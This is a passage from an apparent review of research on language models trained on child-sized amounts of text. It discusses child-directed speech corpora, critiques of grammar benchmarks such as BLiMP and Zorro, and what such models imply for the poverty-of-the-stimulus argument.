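Speech to children is simple too, but people produced it without help from a larger model. Researchers disagree about whether it is better training text than ordinary writing. In Mueller and Linzen's experiments, models learned more about forming questions from 5 million words of it than from 100 million words of Wikipedia. PoSH-Bench offers another point in favour of speech to children, since models trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia did poorly on *wanna*, a form that belongs to speech.

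Broader comparisons have been less favourable to child-directed speech. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank (2024) compared models trained on the CHILDES transcripts with models trained on film subtitles, Wikipedia, the BabyLM mixture and a set of artificial conversations with children. According to Paraskeva and colleagues' summary, the artificial conversations were better training text than the real ones. Ordering the material by the child's age made no significant difference to the final models, but keeping the utterances of each conversation in their natural order helped. A large model wrote the artificial conversations, so their advantage has the same weakness as the results on TinyStories.

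In 2025, Francesca Padovani and colleagues compared causal and masked models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia, in English, French and German. The Wikipedia models usually did better on existing grammar tests. The researchers then built new minimal pairs that controlled for how often the words occurred in each training corpus, and speech to children still gave no general advantage in syntax.

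These results are compatible with the favourable ones if the benefit is limited to particular constructions. Conversation contains many more questions than an encyclopedia does, so it gives a model more examples of auxiliary verbs at the front of questions, but fewer of the long noun phrases and rarer words that fill much of BLiMP. Even for questions, the advantage is unreliable. Yedetore and colleagues' models, trained on nearly 9 million words of speech to children, preferred the wrong rule for forming questions.

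## Objections to the tests and to what small models are taken to show

Two claims rest on these experiments. The first is that a model of a given design passes most grammar tests after training on so many million words. The second is that if a model can learn grammar from that much text, perhaps a child can too, without any innate grammar. Objections to the tests weaken both claims. Objections that models learn under conditions unlike a child's mostly weaken the second, though two of them also affect the estimates of how much text a model needs.

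### Whether a test should need two sentences

People can tell that *The cats annoys Tim* is wrong without seeing the correct version. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that a model that needs to compare the two versions is therefore unlike a person. They add that if probability reflected grammar, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) reply in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a model could have learned the grammar well and still have no such cut-off.

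They treat the probability of a sentence s as depending on its message, m, and on whether the speaker expresses that message grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and g

They assume that each message has one grammatical wording, that errors are rare, and that a faulty sentence usually comes from the message of a very similar correct one. The formula then reduces to two approximations:

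log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(faulty sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

Here ε is the small probability of an error and c is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the effect of the error.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error lowers a sentence's log probability by 7. A commonplace message might score −25 when correct and −32 when faulty, and an unusual one −40 and −47. The correct sentence scores higher in both pairs, but the faulty commonplace sentence is still more probable than the correct unusual one, so no cut-off can separate correct sentences from faulty ones. GPT-2, for example, gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Length has the same effect. A model gives every sentence some probability, so for any faulty sentence there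 are infinitely many longer, correct ones that are less probable.

Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, using two models for each language. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together. This is weak support, because sentences that share nearly all their words would show the same pattern under almost any model. A better test used sentences that people had rated one at a time, taken from a linguistics journal for English and a textbook for Chinese. Pairs with a larger gap in people's ratings tended to have a larger gap in the model's log-probabilities. This partly answers Leivada and colleagues, since the human ratings involved no direct comparison. In English, the relationship also weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the account predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

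When all the English sentences were pooled instead of paired, the models' scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one was at most 75% with all five ways of scoring a sentence, although the same models chose correctly in about 80% of matched pairs. Matching therefore helps, but only modestly compared with the best of the five scores.

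Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical would be closer to what people do, but it would also test whether the model understands the question. A model could learn the grammar from text that never contains the word *grammatical*. This matters most for small models, which are poor at following instructions. The objection that models and people are given different tasks also has less force against BLiMP than against some other comparisons, because BLiMP's human judges chose between two sentences, as the models do.

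### Pairs that a simple rule can solve

Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues raise a more damaging objection in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, which is that BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and a reader who knows a template can often pick the right sentence without any idea of sentence structure. In four of the six subject–verb agreement paradigms, the verb directly follows its subject, so a model that tracks pairs of neighbouring words could pass. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so a model could pass by matching the verb to the first noun.

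They wrote one such rule for every paradigm in BLiMP and in Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary. For one Zorro paradigm, the rule is to choose the sentence whose third-last word is *the*. The rules averaged 84% on BLiMP and 94% on Zorro, and got every item right in 14 paradigms of each. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 86% on BLiMP, close to the rules' average. But they knew the answers when they wrote the rules, while a language model has to pass all 67 BLiMP paradigms with a single set of probabilities and no hint of what each one tests. The rules therefore show that a model could pass without knowing structure, but they don't show that any model does so.

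Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' second check used no knowledge of the answers. They trained two 5-gram models on speech to children, one on the words and one on parts of speech, and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small masked model trained on the same text. At least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's. If a pair counts as solved when either 5-gram model gets it right, the two together score 83% on Zorro, compared with BabyBERTa's 79%. This last comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because two models guessing at random would reach 75% by the same method.

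Warstadt and colleagues used templates because ordinary text contains few ungrammatical sentences and a template can produce a thousand sentence pairs that isolate the same contrast. An earlier method, switching verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural, works only for agreement. Another, translating sentences into a foreign language and back, produces varied mistakes but doesn't let researchers choose which ones.

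Vázquez Martínez and colleagues prefer hand-written sentences, and tested models on 519 types of sentence from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight examples of each, arranged into 2,391 pairs. The gap between every model and people was wider than on BLiMP. Once the scores allowed for word frequency and sentence length, a trigram model, which predicts a word from the two before it, did as well as the BabyBERTa models and nearly as well as a RoBERTa trained on 10 million words. The trigram model was trained on 100 million words, so the comparison slightly favours it. Even so, this is a poor result for a neural model that should have learned most of English grammar.

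They also measured how much judgments varied among the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but differ in some words. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. There was no sign that more training text reduced the models' variation. Scores based on structure alone should vary little, but on Hu and colleagues' account, a sentence's probability should vary even in a model that knows the rule, because changing the words changes the message. Low variation is not a good sign of grammatical knowledge either, since the trigram model's raw probabilities came closest to people's ratings on this measure, at 0.33.

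Hu and colleagues say this study may underestimate models because its pairs are too loosely matched. The journal data they used also has loosely matched pairs, such as a sentence about falling apples paired with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. They removed the quarter of pairs that differed most in wording before comparing models with people. They also used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which were trained on far more text than BabyBERTa, so differences in the models as well as the pairs may explain why the two studies disagree.

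These objections push estimates of how much text a model needs to learn grammar in opposite directions. A model that passes a test by using a surface pattern gets credit for grammar too early, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate may be too high if a test pair mixes meaning with grammar, since a model that knows the rule may still fail. The first problem seems worse at the lower end of the range, because much of the early gain on BLiMP comes from agreement, where neighbouring words often indicate the answer.

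### Which human score to use

A model trained on 100 million words can score within three points of individual human judges on BLiMP (88.6%) but ten points below their majority vote (96.4%). Wilcox and colleagues describe the best 2023 entries as a few percentage points short of human performance, while Bazin and colleagues conclude from similar scores that the models do not reach it. Bazin and colleagues treat roughly 90% as high performance but suggest that the majority vote may be the more accurate baseline.

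The figures for single paradigms are much less certain than either average. Each rests on about 100 judgments of only five pairs. Even if those judgments were independent, an estimate of a true accuracy of 88.6% would typically be off by about 3 points, and repeating the same five pairs makes the uncertainty larger. A model's lead of a few points over people on one paradigm is therefore weak evidence that the model is more accurate.

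One could also object that adults are the wrong comparison for a model of a child. Bazin and colleagues answer that children process syntax much like adults by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. In any case, the choice of baseline affects only claims about human-level grammar, not where a learning curve flattens.

### The retrospective on small models

In September 2026, Bazin and colleagues compared nine studies of models trained on about as many words as a child might hear. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any syntactic benchmark, and accuracy was lower on the constructions that matter for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Much of the learning happened within the first 10 million words. Masked models outscored causal ones, and making the training text more like what children hear had mixed effects.

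The second finding depends on which of their numbers is right. Their text gives GPT-BERT, the strongest model, a score of 81% on BLiMP after 10 million words, but their results table gives 71%. The model scored 86% after 100 million words, so by 10 million it had made 86% of that gain over chance if the text is right, or 58% if the table is. The table may be wrong, since it also gives 71% for the next model. Bazin and colleagues add that models hardly improve with more text on constructions they fail at 10 million words. That holds for question formation but not generally, since by 100 million words the MiniBERTas had improved on islands and PoSH-Bench's transformers on binding.

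On the effect of child-like text, they report the share of transcribed speech in each corpus. The table lists this share beside their BLiMP scores after training on 100 million words.

| Model | Transcribed speech | Speech to children | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 19% | 10% | 86% |
| ELC-BERT | 56% | 11% | 85% |
| 2025 diffusion model | 58% | 29% | 77% |
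| GPT-2 | 58% | 29% | 75% |

In the table, models trained on more speech are not better at grammar, but they also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. Their review includes a cleaner comparison, in which the same GPT-2 design was trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Both versions scored 61%.

Bazin and colleagues argue that if these networks learned as children do, bringing the training text closer to a child's experience should change the results. Since it mostly doesn't, they infer that networks and children learn differently. Perhaps children also respond to things that a transcript leaves out, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them. But linguists disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters to them, which weakens the inference. Bazin and colleagues note that Tsimane children in Bolivia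 hear very little of it, while studies of English learners suggest that it helps and that overheard speech helps much less.

Some psycholinguists and philosophers have cited language models as a refutation of the poverty of the stimulus argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that high, consistent scores still require far more text than a child hears, so the models have not shown that syntax is learnable without language-specific biases. The models have not shown that such biases are necessary either, since a different network might succeed. Bazin and colleagues direct this criticism at people who cite the BabyLM Challenge, and say that its organisers never claimed a refutation.

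### How childlike the training is

Many of these studies aim for a "developmentally plausible" corpus, but researchers have not agreed on what that means. Children hear stories read aloud, which have richer vocabulary and syntax than conversation, so some written text belongs in the mixture, but nobody knows how much. It is also unclear how to weigh a film subtitle against a sentence from a parent who is pointing at something. CHILDES also includes the children's own speech. Bazin and colleagues found that the 2025 winner on 10 million words used no speech to children, while such speech makes up 18% to 40% of the text in PoSH-Bench's corpora.

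This vagueness matters mainly for claims that a model has had a childhood's worth of language. It has little effect on the claim about models, because the MiniBERTas learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, and the result still holds for that kind of text.

Repeated passes over a corpus affect both the comparison with children and the claim about how much text models need. The 2026 BabyLM rules allow ten passes over a corpus of 100 million words, for a total of a billion. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 140 years to hear that many. Wilcox and colleagues leave open whether such repetition is realistic. A model that read its corpus only once would probably need a larger one to learn as much.

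Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that even a perfect match between a model's total number of words and a child's would ignore when children learn each part of the grammar. Children learn word order and basic inflection from perhaps a tenth of the 100 million words, and passives and sentences like *give the dog a bone* much later. A neural model of the English past tense learned to add *-ed* from over 3,000 verbs, while children learn it by about the age of three, when they know some 300. Children also reach the same grammar from different vocabularies. Among six children recorded from age one to three, any two shared fewer than a fifth of their first 100 words on average, yet their grammars were very similar. Researchers cannot test any of this with a final score at 100 million words, but they could by comparing checkpoints with records of what children know at each age.

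### What the learner brings with it

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, approaches small models through research on reading. According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of processing a word rises linearly with −log p, where p is the word's probability in context, so less probable words are harder. Cotterell proves that, under mild conditions, every pattern of reading difficulty has a language model that fits it. The theory therefore predicts nothing until researchers have an independent reason to choose one model over another.

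Cotterell sees two problems with looking for that reason in a model trained on a child's amount of language. First, the model's behaviour depends largely on its architecture, training algorithm and random starting parameters, so psychologists would have to justify those choices instead. With enough text, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the probabilities of its source, whatever preferences it started with, but a small corpus gives no such guarantee. Second, such a model represents what children hear, while the reading data come from adults.

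The BabyLM results support the first point, since a better model design and training method raised BLiMP accuracy more than a tenfold increase in text did. The amount of text needed to learn syntax therefore depends on both the learner and the corpus, and the range of 10 to 100 million words applies to the designs people have tried.

Every learner has biases, and the poverty of the stimulus argument about children concerns biases specific to language. A small transformer that learned a disputed rule would still be evidence against the argument, even if its biases were strong, as long as they were general ones.

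### Why researchers train small models anyway

Wilcox and colleagues defend human-scale models as a way to show that a rule is learnable in principle without built-in linguistic knowledge, although children may learn it differently. The demonstration counts only if the network had no decisive advantage over a child. Models have the advantage of getting text already divided into words, while children have to find the words in a stream of sound. Models also have a disadvantage, because in pretraining they only observe language and never take part in a conversation. Wilcox and colleagues judge that ready-made words do not invalidate the comparison for syntax, but that training on thousands of times as many sentences as a child hears does.

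Vázquez Martínez and colleagues dispute the basis of this reasoning. If a test has a shortcut, a model's success on it doesn't prove that something is learnable, and many of BLiMP's tests have one. For the argument about children, the choice of benchmark therefore matters more than another few points of accuracy.

Small models have other uses that don't depend on this argument, such as modeling human reading times. Larger models fit reading times better up to a point, then worse. One explanation is that very large models predict rare words better than people do, and so underestimate how long readers spend on them. Cotterell takes the decline as evidence that the model that best predicts a corpus is not the best model of a reader. He also cites work that found the middle layers of large models align well with human data, so the decline may come partly from measuring only the final layer.

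Researchers can also control what goes into a small corpus. The experiments that removed particular sentences depended on knowing what the training text contained, which is seldom possible at web scale. The Pile, a large public corpus, is about 97% English, but its creators could not reliably say which languages make up the rest. A small model is also cheap enough to train several times, while large training projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

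Yang and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from PoSH-Bench than Bazin and colleagues do, partly because they require less of the models. They ask whether a model is sensitive to structure and whether it improves as children do, and they don't expect a perfect score, since people make mistakes too. They count the above-chance results at 10 million words, without direct evidence or built-in syntax, as a challenge to the idea that innate syntax is the only route, though above chance is a low standard. They agree that the models fall behind children. They suggest that either speech contains structure that these networks fail to use, or children bring something beyond this kind of statistical learning.
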